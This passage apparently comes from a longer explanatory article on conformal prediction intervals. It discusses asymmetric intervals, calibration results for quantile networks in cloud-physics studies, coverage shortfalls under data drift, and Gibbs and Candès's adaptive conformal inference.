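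This is evidence for lopsided intervals but not for neural networks. The new method uses kernels, which predict from an example's similarity to the training examples, and the quantile regression used random forests, which average many decision trees. Allain and colleagues say their method works best with up to about 15 inputs.

Asymmetric intervals also helped in some tests where the noise was symmetric. If a point forecast is too low in some region, most of its errors there are positive, and an interval that extends further upwards compensates. When Allain and colleagues replaced the fitted forecast with the true mean in one such test, the method chose fully asymmetric intervals less often. Lopsided errors on held-out data therefore don't prove that the noise is lopsided.

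### Calibration in cloud physics

The weather-model study by Simm and colleagues shows how calibration affects six quantile networks, each trained on about 11 million examples. The calibration and test sets had 1.6 million examples each, and the target coverage was 90%.

| Process | Quantile network, before calibration | Quantile network, after calibration | Constant band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Droplets merging into raindrops | 89.7% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
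| Raindrops collecting droplets | 87.2% | 90.4% | 91.4% |
| Rain evaporating | 95.7% | 90.1% | 87.6% |
| Rain freezing | 83.7% | 89.0% | 90.5% |
| Ice melting to rain | 90.9% | 90.6% | 90.0% |
| Liquid freezing onto ice | 92.6% | 89.4% | 90.7% |

Calibration reduced the average distance from the target from 3.1 to 0.5 percentage points. It corrected errors in both directions, widening the intervals for freezing rain and narrowing those for evaporation.

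The constant band's coverage was closer to 90% for three of the six processes. With random forests in place of networks, it covered 90.2% of cases for merging droplets, against 86.4% for calibrated quantiles. Calibration had lowered the quantile forest's coverage from 89.5%. Simm and colleagues still prefer calibrated quantiles because the constant band's advantage is only in overall coverage, and it misses too many of the largest rates.

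They suggest that chance or mild violations of exchangeability may have caused the shortfalls. If the 1.6 million test cases were independent, chance alone would move the measured coverage by only about 0.02 points. But the training and calibration cases came from the same six simulated days in 2022, and the test cases came from seven days in 2023. Neighbouring points in one day's weather are similar, so the data contain far less information than the same number of independent cases would. The calibration cases may also have resembled the training cases too closely, which would make a model's intervals look better than they are and lead calibration to narrow them too much.

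The follow-up study *PRecover 1.0* (Simm, Beucler and Hoose, 2026) had a similar shortfall. It reconstructs 25 cloud-process rates that a weather model calculated but did not save. One model first classifies a process as active or inactive in a given place, and a second predicts the rate where the process is classified as active. The calibration set contains the cases that the first model classified as active, including those it misclassified, so that it matches the cases the second model is used on.

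Even so, coverage was 88.1% for rates at a single moment and 87.0% for rates added up over time, against a target of 90%. The study also rounds the bounds outwards to powers of ten to make them easier to read. Simm and colleagues say this gives up the formal conformal guarantee. But outward rounding only enlarges an interval, so it cannot explain the low coverage. The test days again came from a later year than the calibration days.

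### When the data drift

Data can drift because the mix of inputs changes, or because outcomes change for the same inputs. Correct learned widths help when the mix changes. If the noisy group grows from half of all cases to 80%, intervals with 90% coverage in each group still cover 90% overall. The constant band covers only 84%, because it was calibrated on the old mix.

Intervals with the correct widths for old data can be wrong once the distribution of outcomes changes. If the standard deviation in the noisy group rises from 4 to 6, the old intervals cover only 73% of that group, and overall coverage falls to 81%. The conformal guarantee no longer applies, because the calibration cases come from before the change. Schlueter and colleagues' networks had this kind of problem during the gas price shock.

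Recalibrating with one shared correction, based on cases from after the change, would move every bound outwards by about 1.2 and bring overall coverage back to 90%, but coverage would be more than 99% in the quiet group and about 80% in the noisy one. To recover the right pattern of widths, the forecaster has to retrain the network on new data, which may be scarce just after a change.

If outcomes arrive one after another, the forecaster can keep adjusting the intervals. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a simple rule for doing so in 2021, called adaptive conformal inference. After each miss, the forecaster raises the nominal level slightly, which widens the next interval. After each covered outcome, the forecaster lowers the level by a smaller amount. For a 90% target, each increase is nine times as large as each decrease, so they cancel out when nine outcomes in ten fall inside their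 intervals.

This keeps long-run coverage near the target even without exchangeability. But the rule reacts only after misses, so coverage can be too low just after a sudden change and too high later. It also adjusts one level for all inputs, so a run of misses on Friday evenings would widen the next midday interval even if midday traffic had not changed.
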